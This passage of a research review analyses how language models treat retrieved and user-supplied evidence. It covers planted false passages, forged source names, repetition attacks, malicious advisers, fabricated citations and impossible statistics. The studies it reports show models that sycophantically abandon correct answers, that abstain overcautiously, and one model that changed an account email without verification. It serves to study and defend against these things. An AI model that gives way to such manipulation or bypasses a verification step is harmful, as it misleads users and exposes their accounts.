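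The models were Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all in compressed versions that run on a home computer's graphics card. Every reply had to include a decision to answer or abstain. Setiawan compared five policies:

| Policy | What it does | Answered, misleading | Answered, supportive | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | Tells the model to use only the passages | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
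| Abstention rule | Also tells it to abstain if they contain too little information | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition |
| Reasoning | Also tells it to reason step by step about whether they are sufficient | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Memory comparison | Applies the abstention rule, then abstains if the answer differs from the closed-book answer | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Entailment check | Applies the abstention rule, then abstains if any passage contradicts the closed-book answer | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

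The figures are averages across the three models and two sets of questions. The last column shows how often another policy makes a model abstain on questions that it answers correctly from supportive passages under the abstention rule.

Under the abstention rule, 41.6% of the misleading questions were answered, but almost none of the questions with missing evidence were. Of the answers to misleading questions under this rule, 63% repeated the planted name or number, and only 3% were correct. The 59.6% given earlier is for the answers under all five policies combined.

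The low rate for missing evidence depends partly on the prompt. With the plain instruction, Phi-4-mini answered 26.7% of the Natural Questions items that lacked evidence. Models can also be more likely to answer without enough evidence when the text is related to the question than when it is irrelevant. In *I Don't Know* (2026), four versions of a RAG system were given 30 questions with irrelevant passages. They expressed uncertainty in 114 of 120 cases with a GPT model and in all 120 with a Mistral model. When the passages were relevant but incomplete, the basic GPT version answered 19 of the 30 questions confidently, almost as many as the 22 it answered confidently from fully relevant passages.

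In GRAB-RAG, models under the abstention rule answered an average of 62.9% of the misleading cases from Natural Questions but only 20.3% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that a swap often breaks the chain of facts that a HotpotQA question requires, and that models detect the inconsistency.

A simpler explanation is that models may abstain because the evidence is incomplete, without noticing anything false. HotpotQA questions need two passages, but the misleading condition includes only one of the two, in altered form, along with four passages that don't contain the answer. Natural Questions is the cleaner test, and its rates are much worse.

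Asking the models for reasoning helped only Phi-4-mini. On Natural Questions, it answered 25.7% of misleading cases, down from 43.1%, while the rates for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B barely changed. The models were asked only whether the evidence was sufficient, so even a model that reasoned perfectly would have approved the Anne Archer passage.

### Why checking against memory discards good answers

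In the memory comparison, the system takes the answer from the abstention rule and asks the model the same question without any passages. If the model abstains or states a confidence below 50, the system keeps the first answer. Otherwise, it compares the wording of the two answers and abstains unless they nearly match.

With the Anne Archer passage, this works if the model recalls Tami Lynn. If the model recalls nothing, the system accepts the false answer. If the model recalls a third singer, the system rejects the altered passage, but it would reject the original for the same reason.

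The models often recalled wrong answers. On the questions with altered passages, their closed-book answers were correct only 12.0% of the time overall. The highest accuracy was 32.7%, for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. Yet when the models answered from memory, their average stated confidence was 91.4 out of 100. A confidence threshold of 50 therefore excluded very few wrong answers, and the comparison between passages and recalled answers rejected many true passages because they contradicted wrong answers the models had given with high confidence.

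The entailment check uses a separate language model to classify each passage as supporting the closed-book answer, contradicting it or doing neither. This preserves more correct answers than comparing wording does, because different wordings of the same answer no longer count as a conflict.

But this policy can't help when the model's memory and the passage contain the same error. If the model also recalls Anne Archer, its memory matches the altered passage, and the system returns the wrong name. Setiawan says this is why Llama-3.1-8B produced no correct answers to misleading questions from Natural Questions under this policy. The model answered only about 15 of them, and some of the false answers could have passed because it gave no confident closed-book answer.

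Random swaps should seldom match a model's own mistakes. Such matches are probably more common on the web, where a popular misconception can appear both in a model's training text and in the pages a search finds.

Setiawan tested how much of the loss came from wrong closed-book answers by repeating the entailment check with the correct answers instead, for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. With supportive passages, the share of correct answers lost fell from 30.5% to 1.1%. In the degraded condition, it was still 58.3%, although none of those passages had been altered. The check seems to treat related passages that lack the answer as contradictions.

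This affects how well the policies appear to work. Supportive passages contain no unrelated material, while the misleading condition contains four passages of it, so a policy could separate the two by reacting to the unrelated passages. The degraded condition makes a fairer comparison. The next table uses Setiawan's results for Natural Questions, averaged over the three models, to calculate d′, where higher values mean better separation of true passages from altered ones:

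| Policy | Answered, degraded | Answered, misleading | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 92.3% | 81.2% | 0.54 |
| Abstention rule | 79.8% | 62.9% | 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 75.4% | 56.8% | 0.52 |
| Memory comparison | 27.7% | 18.3% | 0.31 |
| Entailment check | 37.1% | 19.0% | 0.55 |

None of the policies clearly improved on the plain instruction. Answer rates fell mostly because the models became less willing to answer in general, and the memory comparison made them less selective. These values are rough, because the figures for degraded evidence cover all 500 questions and those for misleading evidence cover only 202. They also hide differences between models. The entailment check raised Llama-3.1-8B's d′ from 0.79 under the plain instruction to 1.01, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's.

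Setiawan concludes that misleading passages make models sure of their wrong answers, but the reported calibration errors can't confirm this. When evidence is missing or misleading, the scoring counts abstention as correct, but the memory comparison sets its confidence to zero whenever it abstains. If it always abstained, its accuracy would be 100%, but its confidence would fall in the lowest bin, which has a midpoint of 5%. Its calibration error would therefore be 0.95, the worst possible score. The reported error for missing evidence was 0.950, so this figure reflects nearly perfect behaviour.

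### Obedience or belief

The abstention rule limits the model to the passages and tells it to abstain if they contain too little information. The Anne Archer passage contains enough, so a model that repeats the name is following its instructions, and answering "Tami Lynn" would break them. The scoring accepts only abstention, which the instructions didn't call for here. Zhou and colleagues also told their models to use only facts from the sources and to admit ignorance if the information was insufficient.

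In most cases, the models also had no good basis for rejecting the altered passage, because they couldn't recall the right answer. When a model has neither that knowledge nor a clue about the source, the formulas for testimony give the same result for the original and the altered passage.

Despite these objections, GRAB-RAG is good evidence for Setiawan's main claim, that an instruction to abstain when information is insufficient doesn't protect users from false passages. The objections make it much weaker evidence that the models believed the passages or were unable to doubt them.

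Obedience doesn't fully explain the results, though, because an obedient reader would have repeated the planted answer. Under the abstention rule, about a third of the answers to misleading questions were neither the planted answer nor the correct one. Some of these may still be repeats, because the scoring requires the full name and would miss a shortened form such as "Archer".

The best way to test for obedience is to keep the text the same and change the instruction. Jeripity Venkata found that telling models to use their own knowledge sharply reduced how often they followed a false sentence. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) used a similar design on RAG questions in *When Context Misleads*. They compared a strict prompt, which told the model to answer from the context, with a truth-seeking prompt, which warned that the context might be misleading and asked for the factually correct answer if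 the context conflicted with world knowledge.

Jin and colleagues compared ordinary RAG under the truth-seeking prompt with a method that shifts the output probabilities towards the model's closed-book answer. The method raised accuracy on questions with false contexts by up to 65.4 percentage points, though this figure comes from the most favourable combination of model and test and isn't typical. For that combination, ordinary RAG could have been right at most 34.6% of the time despite the warning, so obedience is a poor explanation for the failure. The method adds no outside information, so the model must already have had the extra correct answers in its parametric knowledge.

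Wallat and colleagues' results point the same way, because their models often adopted false answers despite instructions to evaluate each passage critically.

### Asking again after a false answer

Another approach is to ask the model again after it has accepted a false claim. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) did this in *Knowledge After Collapse*. They began with 1,500 factual questions and kept those that a model answered correctly in two different wordings. A user then contradicted the model, confidently asserted a false answer, insisted on it, and finally appealed to an authority. Once the model adopted the false answer, they saved the conversation and continued it in several separate ways.

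Models that adopted false answers at similar rates differed widely in how often they corrected them when asked again in the same conversation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B adopted the false answer on 62 of 67 questions, then answered all 62 correctly. Llama-3.2-3B adopted it on 300 of 313, then answered only 24 of those 300 correctly. It answered 267 of the 300 correctly in a fresh conversation, so it hadn't lost access to the facts.

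The prompts in these two conditions were worded differently, so Dutta and colleagues ran a stricter comparison on 46 of Llama-3.2-3B's false answers. Every prompt ended by asking the model to answer from its own knowledge and disregard earlier claims. The model answered 16 correctly when the prompt included the full conversation, and 42 correctly when the earlier conversation contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment. Telling the model to ignore the false claim was therefore much less effective than removing the claim. The full conversation also included the model's own statement of the false answer, so its failure may come partly from staying consistent with that answer.

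A model that fails to recover the right answer sometimes abstains or hedges instead of repeating the false one. In a related test, five models gave 126 replies with the full conversation in the prompt. They answered correctly in 68, endorsed the false answer in 20, abstained or hedged in 36, and gave some other answer in 2. A test that recorded only whether each reply was correct would count the 36 cautious replies and the 20 false ones as the same failure.

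Dutta and colleagues also tested six larger models, with about 20 to 120 billion parameters. These models adopted a false answer 87 times in the saved conversations. When asked again, they answered correctly in 79 of those cases in the same conversation and in 75 in a fresh one, so the false claim rarely had a lasting effect. In the Qwen 3.5 family, larger models were less likely to adopt a false answer. On the 78 questions that all three sizes had answered correctly beforehand, the 9-billion-parameter model did so 44.9 percentage points less often than the 2-billion-parameter one.

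These results come from arguments with a user, where a model may agree out of deference and correct itself when the pressure stops. A retrieved passage does not put that pressure on the model. A RAG system also normally answers only once, so the user sees the false answer even if a second question would have produced the right one.

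## Judging a source when the model has no knowledge of its own

When a model rejects a false passage about a real singer, it may have judged the passage or remembered the singer's name. Researchers can rule out memory by asking about things they have made up, such as the budget of a fictional agency. The model can then rely only on the text and its source. According to the formulas for testimony, a reader in this position should have confidence in a report equal to the source's accuracy.

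### From encyclopedia to unsigned rant

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, used this method to test what they call media literacy. They invented 600 entities (200 US government agencies, 200 crimes and 200 natural disasters) and gave each a numerical fact, such as a number of employees or a death toll. GPT-4o wrote documents stating these facts in the style of seven sources: Encyclopedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, the discussion site Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, the story site fanfiction.net, and an "Unknown" source of rambling, conspiratorial, anonymous texts. In one pair of documents, an encyclopedia entry gives a disability institute a budget of $11 billion, while a character in a fan-fiction story remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion.

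Each document came with a web address, and the researchers added irrelevant web pages to imitate the results of a search. The prompt told the model to evaluate the quality of the sources, discard the less trustworthy ones, and reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. There were three tasks:

- **Single source.** The model received one document from 4chan, fanfiction.net or the unknown source, and a question that the document answered. Only abstention counted as correct.
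- **Contradiction.** The model received a reliable document and an unreliable one with a slightly different number. Only the reliable number counted as correct.
- **Summary.** The model wrote a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document that contained different facts. Including the unreliable document's fact counted as an error.

The next table gives error rates for five of the ten models, averaged over 4chan, fan fiction and the unknown source:

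| Model | Single source | Contradiction | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 17.3% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7, without reasoning | 93.4% | 16.3% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8% | 6.9% | 10.0% |
| o4-mini | 97.4% | 3.5% | 31.2% |
| o3 | 99.7% | 6.1% | 47.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that often declined to repeat a lone untrustworthy document, and its lowest error rate was still 37.3%, with 4chan as the source. The other nine models had error rates of at least 83% with all three sources. All ten models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

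### Why a lone bad source is harder to reject

The contradiction task shows that the models used information about the sources. Picking one of the two numbers at random would be wrong half the time, but o4-mini was wrong in only 3.5% of cases. But when o4-mini had only an untrustworthy document, it almost always repeated the document's number.

One explanation is that a model can choose between two documents by ranking their sources, but to reject a lone document it needs an absolute standard for how often a source like 4chan must be right to be worth repeating. A model could rank every source correctly and still lack that standard.

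The prompt may also have contributed. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe it as an explicit instruction to ignore sources that are not unambiguously trustworthy, but the instruction is to discard those that are "less trustworthy". That instruction is clear when two documents compete and much less clear when only one is relevant. The prompt also required the model to write only the answer, so it couldn't reply that a fan-fiction story gives the budget as $9.5 billion. That reply would have been more useful than repeating the number as fact or saying "I don't know".

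Ahdritz and Kleiman report that all the models could correctly identify the better sources when asked, and they conclude that models don't consistently act on their own judgements. They give no scores for the stated judgements, so the size of this gap is unknown. In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote while planning a summary that fan fiction is creative writing and that it should use the story's details only if another source corroborated them. Its finished summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the story.

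In the contradiction task, the four models that reason before answering made errors in 3% to 7% of cases, compared with 16% to 30% for the other six. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that reasoning lets a model write down its judgement of each source and then use it. Their figures don't support their claim that reasoning models did much better in all three tasks. In the single-source task, o3 failed almost every time, and in the summary task it made more errors than GPT-4o. Reasoning seems to have helped most when the model had to choose between two conflicting answers.

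Some of the errors came from excessive caution. Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the contradiction task with pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from a website with a record of unreliable reporting. They inserted conflicting versions of a trivial detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt, into the two articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error rate of 24%, but most of these errors were abstentions (about 22% of cases), so it rarely gave the unreliable article's answer. In one explanation, it rated the Reuters article as more trustworthy but still abstained because the two articles disagreed.

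GPT-4o's error rate was also higher with the real articles, at 28.8%, than with the synthetic documents, where it averaged 20.3%. The real articles were all written as news, so the models could rely less on style. Llama 3.3 70B also tended to favour whichever document came first, and GPT-4o whichever came last, by around 20 percentage points in some pairings.

### A preference for institutions

The SMeL Test changed a document's style and web address together, so it can't show how much each mattered. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert kept the style constant and changed only the name of the source. They gave models two tables about the same invented person, building or event, and the tables differed in only one value, such as a date of birth. The study used 7,440 of these pairs and 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

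The sources were invented as well. They included government agencies with names like "Civil Registry of" followed by a fictional place, newspapers with names like "The Herald" of such a place, social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505, and ordinary people such as Natalie Kennedy. The researchers measured how much a model's answer changed when they added the names:

source preference = P(answer A | tables with sources) − P(answer A | tables without sources)

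They presented every pair in both orders so that a tendency to favour the first table would not be mistaken for a preference for its source.

All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". Their combined ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and ordinary people and social media users last. Eleven of the models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

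The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without any tables. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model stated the same preference that its behaviour showed, but more strongly. In 38, about a fifth, the model stated one significant preference and acted on the opposite one. This is better evidence than the SMeL examples that the sources a model says it trusts can differ from those it trusts in its answers, although here the two usually agreed.

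Wan and colleagues (2024) earlier examined what makes evidence influence a model's answer, without varying who provided it. A page's relevance to the question mattered more than stylistic signs of credibility. This is compatible with *Whose Facts Win?*, because the tables in that study were equally relevant and the models had little except the source to choose by. On the open web, where pages vary in relevance, a source's name may have less influence.

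### How repetition reverses the preference

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether more support for a social media claim could outweigh a government agency. They added that support in three ways and measured the average change in source preference:

| Support for the social media claim | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 |
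| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 |

In the first two cases, all the models switched to the social media claim. In the third, they kept their preference for the government.

Showing the same table twice had nearly five times the effect of naming a second user. This is almost the reverse of what the formulas for testimony require, because only an independent second source adds evidence. The researchers compare this to the illusory truth effect in psychology, in which people rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before. In a RAG system, several copies of one unreliable article could therefore outweigh a better source.

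Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers therefore trained one of the smallest models, Gemma-3-4B, to ignore repetition. They recorded an unchanged copy's answers to prompts without repetition, then trained another copy to give the same answers when one of the tables appeared twice. A smaller part of the training kept its answers to ordinary prompts from changing.

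The training, together with a prompt to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government table competed with an unattributed one. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. When the government competed with social media users, the effect fell by 78.3%. The training examples included only newspapers and ordinary people, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of source.

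These results come from a single small model and from exact copies of short tables. The researchers acknowledge that a developer could delete the duplicates here, but this is harder with real documents that repeat a claim in different words. The training also copies the original model's preferences whether or not they are justified, so it makes trust more consistent but not more accurate.

### Good judgement or trust in a label?

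Preferring a government registry to an anonymous account is sensible if registries are right more often. Because the sources were invented, the models could not have known their track records and had to rely on general assumptions about registries and newspapers, as a person would.

However, this also means the models trusted newspapers that had never published anything, based on a name that anyone could put on a page. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models that process both images and text respond to eight news outlets, warns that someone could exploit a source's identity to launder or suppress content. Someone could also fake the appearance of careful evidence, as in Pradhan and Goley's test with impossible statistics.

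How much forgery matters depends on whether it is random or targeted. Suppose that genuine registry pages are right 95% of the time, anonymous posts are right 60% of the time, and forged registry pages are always false. If the forgeries are random, about 37% of the pages with a registry's name would have to be forged before such pages were no more accurate than anonymous posts. But if a forger targets one company, most of the pages with a registry's name that a search finds about that company could be false, even if such pages are accurate on average.

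Genuine institutions also make mistakes, such as the labour department's misprinted minimum wage. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good but point out that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalized people are sometimes more credible than the official view. They also cite a 1951 experiment by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss, in which American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A reader who always ranked newspapers above individuals would misjudge these two sources.

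The preference is therefore a reasonable starting point, as long as it changes in response to good evidence. There is reason to doubt that it does, because repetition overturned the preference without adding any evidence.

### One false article at the top of a search

A model with a search tool can look for other sources instead of relying on a label. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether models do this. They used GPT-5 to invent four worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, some of them unreliable by design. They asked 587 questions about these worlds, having removed any that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four attempts.

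In an experiment, six OpenAI models could search and read almost without limit. GPT-5's accuracy was 65.1% when the first search worked normally. It fell to 18.2% when the top result of that search was a false article with details such as made-up statistics, studies or quotations, even though the true articles were still available. Accuracy dropped similarly for o3, o1 and GPT-4o.

The models could have detected the false article by comparing sources, because several independent articles supported each true claim, while the false claim typically appeared in only one. But they rarely searched further for genuine corroboration when sources conflicted, and they remained highly confident when they were wrong. In *Whose Facts Win?*, by contrast, models gave too much weight to copies that were already in the prompt.

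The drop doesn't measure trust in the source alone, because the false article had advantages besides seeming credible. It was the top result, and Shah and Ozgur generated it specifically for the question's topic, while no single true article contained the complete answer. GPT-5, the newest model tested, is from 2025, so newer models might do better.

### Advisers with a motive

A source can know the truth and still want to mislead. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues found that models took a speaker's incentives into account well in controlled settings, but less well with realistic material such as online advertising.

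Robinson and colleagues tested six more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on three kinds of task. The model had to find a safe download among websites that included viruses, choose the best offer from listings that included a scam, or pick the one code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 played an adviser that had the right answer and either recommended it or steered the model away from it. The researchers told the model only that the suggestion came from an external adviser.

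On average, the models solved 71% of the tasks alone, 91% with helpful advice and 31% with malicious advice. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 75% of the download tasks alone and none with malicious advice, but its score on the code tasks fell only from 70% to 60%. There were four download tasks and ten of each other kind, so the figures for individual models are rough.

Unlike in the SMeL Test, the models could inspect the options themselves, and they could recognize bad advice. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the suggested action from −1 to 1, malicious suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones +0.54. The researchers conclude that the models failed because they trusted the advice naively, not because they were unable to evaluate it. But asking for a rating prompts a model to evaluate the advice, which the models may not have done on their own.

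A warning that the advice could be manipulative raised the success rate by 18 percentage points when the advice was malicious, but lowered it by 16 when the advice was helpful. Robinson and colleagues also built a system that prompts the model, without showing it the adviser's message, to make its own choice and to rate the suggested option. The system starts with a trust score of 0.5 for the adviser, adjusts it according to the rating, and follows the advice only if the score is higher than the model's usual success rate on the task.

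With this system, the models solved 67% of the tasks when the advice was malicious and 74% when it was helpful. Both figures are close to the 71% they solved alone, so the system worked mostly by making the models ignore the adviser. If half of all advisers were malicious, the models would succeed about 70% of the time with the system, 61% without it, and 71% if they ignored all advice. One reason the models mostly ignored advice is that a single suggestion can raise the trust score to 0.75 at most, barely above their usual success rate, and two of the three kinds of task involve only one decision.

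### Users who cite a source

Users who disagree with a model can also be right or wrong. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) used questions that a model consistently answered the same way. A simulated user pushed the model towards a different answer, which was right if the model had been wrong and wrong if it had been right. The user pushed in the same words in both cases, so the researchers could use d′ to measure how well each of seven models told valid corrections from false ones.

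GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro did best, with d′ between 1.5 and 1.8, and gave up a correct answer in at most 25% of conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models (3, 8 and 14 billion parameters) had a d′ below 0.9 and gave up correct answers in 53% to 97% of conversations, depending on the model and the kind of pressure. Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer almost every time, whether the user was right or wrong.

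The models could work through these questions again, so the results don't measure trust in the source alone. A closer measure comes from cases where the user named a textbook that supposedly supported the answer but didn't quote it, and the model couldn't consult it. Compared with plain disagreement, this pressure made five of the seven models more likely to give way and four of them worse at telling when the user was right.

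The textbooks were real when the user was right and fabricated when the user was wrong, so a model that recognized the real titles could have used them to decide better. Four models instead got worse at telling when the user was right, which suggests that they gave weight to the mere presence of a citation. More forceful wording had little effect on most models, but it made the two GPT-6 models less likely to give way.

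Telling models to change an answer only for good reasons mostly made them distrust users, whether or not the users were right. When users claimed to be experts, the instruction reduced Llama 3.3 70B's acceptance of wrong answers from 97% to 11%, but also reduced its acceptance of right answers from 99% to 38%.

The models were much harder to influence when they had a reliable way to check a claim. Basta and colleagues also had them act as customer-support agents who were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five of the seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, never made the change without valid verification. Ministral 3B made it without verification in 58 of 672 conversations, and in 45 of these the user had claimed some kind of authority.

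## Recognising a bad text and acting on it

When Robinson and colleagues asked models to rate malicious suggestions, the models rated them poorly, yet models had often followed such suggestions while working on the tasks. Whether a model "can tell" that a text is bad therefore depends on how a researcher checks. Three kinds of check are common. Applied to the altered passage about Tami Lynn, they would work as follows:

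- **Asking.** The researcher asks whether the passage is reliable, and the model replies that it probably isn't.
- **Reading the activations.** A probe trained on the model's activations separates the altered passage from the original.
- **Comparing answers.** The model answers "Tami Lynn" after reading the original but doesn't answer "Anne Archer" after reading the altered version.

A model can pass any one of these checks and fail the others. In *MisleadQA*, models followed about a fifth of the out-of-scope texts that they had separately judged not applicable. In the SMeL Test, models usually picked the better of two sources but repeated a bad one when it was the only source given.

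### Impossible statistics in a group conversation

Pradhan and Goley applied all three checks to the same workplace conversations, in which one of four sources supports its estimate with valid or impossible statistics. Each conversation is about a company's customer retention rate, the return on an advertising campaign, or the prevalence of a disease in a county. The source being tested is an analyst, who gives only an estimate, describes a suitable method, or uses technical jargon from an unrelated kind of analysis. The description of the suitable method is the same whether it comes with valid statistics, impossible statistics or none.

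The score that measures the analyst's influence is the Source Preference Index:

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's, and c is the average of the other sources' estimates. In one conversation, the other sources put customer retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the analyst's margin of error looked suspicious, then estimated 52% to 55%. That gives an SPI between 0.82 and 0.91, meaning the model's estimate was nearly all the way from the other sources' average to the analyst's figure.

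Pradhan and Goley first showed each claim on its own to models that they had told to act as statistical reviewers. The last column gives the range across six models (Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think):

| Figure | The impossible statistic | What is wrong with it | Reviews that named this flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | A 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%, based on 2,400 customers | The interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7% | 95% to 100% |
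| Advertising return | A p-value of 0.00003 from a trial in 14 regions | There are only 3,432 ways to split the regions into two groups of seven, so the p-value can't be below 0.00029 | 0% to 23% |
| Disease prevalence | A correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data | Both measures are too noisy for a correlation that high | 20% to 97% |

A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is, and a p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the campaign had no effect. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would require about eight million customers. "Impossible" is too strong for the disease example, however. Pradhan and Goley put the ceiling for such correlations at about 0.75, but they also cite published values as high as 0.87.

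The models also criticized every valid claim, so Pradhan and Goley counted a detection only when the review named the specific flaw. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a reviewer that lists many possible faults will sometimes include the right one. There is no comparison showing how often the models called a valid interval too narrow. Opus 4.5 at least went beyond criticism and calculated the correct interval from the sample size.

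In the group conversations, adding a suitable method and valid statistics to a bare claim raised the average SPI by 0.445 when the analyst was the only dissenter. Describing the method alone accounted for much of this rise. Adding valid statistics to the method raised the score further, and adding impossible statistics instead raised it about 74% as much. A careful reader would give impossible statistics no extra weight, and might well trust the analyst less because of them.

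### Where the models used what they had noticed

The 74% is an average over three scenarios in which the models behaved very differently. Pradhan and Goley also calculated each source's share of the total influence on a model's estimate, where 25% would mean that all four sources counted equally. For Opus 4.5, the analyst's shares were:

| Figure | Method without statistics | Method with valid statistics | Method with impossible statistics |
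|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Advertising return | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease prevalence | 74% | 75% | 84% |

In the retention scenario, the impossible interval gave the analyst no more influence than leaving the statistics out, which is how a careful reader would treat it. Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern, with a share of 44% for both the impossible interval and no statistics, and 66% for a valid interval. GPT-5.4 came close. The other three models gave the impossible interval some weight, but less than a valid one. These shares include conversations in which other sources agreed with the analyst, so they aren't directly comparable with the 74%.

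In the advertising scenario, Opus 4.5 gave the impossible p-value full weight, but it named that flaw in only 15% of its reviews, so it may not have recognized the problem. Only the disease scenario clearly shows a model recognizing a flaw and ignoring it. Opus 4.5 named the 0.97 correlation as implausible in 96% of its reviews, yet gave the analyst more influence than when the correlation was a realistic 0.71.

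In another experiment that supports this reading, Pradhan and Goley asked the models which source they would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. In the retention scenario, Opus 4.5 chose the analyst 98% of the time when the statistics were valid and 52% when they were impossible. In the disease scenario, it chose the analyst 98% of the time when they were valid and 100% when they were impossible. Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect fabricated statistics but don't use this ability when they combine sources. Their results support a narrower claim, that whether models use it varies with the model and the kind of flaw.

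### Doubts that changed little

Five of the six models wrote out reasoning that Pradhan and Goley could read. Another language model checked whether this reasoning contained doubts about the impossible statistics. Such doubts appeared in 12% to 29% of the retention cases, depending on the model, and in at most 6% of cases in the other two scenarios.

When the models questioned the statistics, they usually still endorsed the analyst. They did so in 48% to 77% of these cases for retention, 84% to 96% for advertising, and from 32% (OLMo) to 96% (Haiku 4.5) for disease prevalence. Opus 4.5 once called the interval "extraordinarily narrow", then described the analyst's figure of 75% as the "most methodologically rigorous" and gave it as its own estimate.

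The rates of questioning are rough estimates. One of the researchers labelled 100 samples by hand. He agreed with 13 of the 21 that the second model had marked as questioning the analyst, and found 11 more that it had missed. Endorsement is easier to recognize, and the two sets of labels agreed on 95 of the 100 samples. But a model can endorse a source and still give it less weight. Opus 4.5 questioned the interval in only 15% of the retention cases, and usually endorsed the analyst even when it did, yet the interval added nothing to the analyst's average influence. Some of the discounting probably didn't appear in the written reasoning.

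Unlike the reviews, the conversations contained three other sources and required the models to produce an estimate instead of looking for errors. Pradhan and Goley attribute the failure to having several sources, but the different task could also explain it. One of their prompts helps to separate these explanations because it kept all four sources but told the models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent and to flag any that weren't.

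This prompt lowered Opus 4.5's SPI from 0.67 to 0.43 for impossible statistics and only from 0.68 to 0.63 for valid ones. When given a general request to check the numbers, Opus 4.5 therefore used much of the ability it had shown as a reviewer. Sonnet 4.5's SPI fell for both kinds (0.64 to 0.49 for impossible statistics, 0.72 to 0.55 for valid ones), and the model became slightly worse at telling them apart. The scores for Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 32B barely changed.

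### Medical claims and the way they are presented

Presentation can also influence how models treat medical claims. The Straits Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that tested 20 models. The models accepted almost 47% of false claims in hospital discharge notes but only 9% of those in Reddit posts. In Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*, Mahmud Omar, one of the researchers, suggests this happens because the models check whether a claim sounds like something a trustworthy source would say, not whether it is true.

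The comparison may not isolate the effect of style. The Straits Times describes the notes as real summaries with a fabricated recommendation inserted, and the Reddit material as common health myths. If so, the claims differed as well as the style, and models have probably read many pages that debunk common myths. But Live Science says the same claim appeared in both styles, which would be a much better test.

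The two reports also conflict on whether an appeal to authority makes models more likely to accept a false claim. According to The Straits Times, models agreed more often when the user claimed to be a senior clinician and endorsed the recommendation, but Omar reports that a senior clinician's endorsement made them more sceptical.

In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) kept the claims constant and varied the evidence for them. They paired each of 500 medical questions with a false claim that a physician had checked. A simulated user either asserted the claim without support, cited an invented journal article, or appealed to invented guidelines and expert consensus. The user made the claim either in the opening question or after the model had answered correctly. The experiment had 1.2 million trials, using five open models of 24 to 235 billion parameters and repeating each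 condition ten times.

The table shows how often the models adopted the false claim:

| When the user made the claim | No evidence | Invented article | Invented guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the opening question | 1.99% | 2.53% | 3.08% |
| After a correct answer | 8.69% | 6.63% | 5.67% |

Invented evidence made a false claim more persuasive at the start of a conversation but less persuasive when the claim challenged a model's earlier answer. Ping and colleagues found from the models' written reasoning that the models spent more effort evaluating the evidence in the second case. When the models gave up a correct answer, their reasoning often returned to their earlier reply. Evidence may weaken a challenge because a citation gives the model something specific to examine, while a contradiction without evidence only prompts it to reconsider its answer.

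The reversal isn't equally clear for every model. After a correct answer, Mistral-Small-24B adopted 14.8% of unsupported claims but only 4.6% of those backed by an invented article. With Qwen2.5-72B, the article raised the rate from 7.9% to 12.6%. The four models other than Mistral-Small-24B averaged about 7% in both conditions, and only the invented guidelines clearly reduced their rate.

Every claim in this experiment was false, so the lower rates don't show that the models judged the evidence correctly. They might have resisted a real article just as strongly. Basta and colleagues also tested cases where the user was right, and found that citing a textbook made most models worse at telling when to give way.

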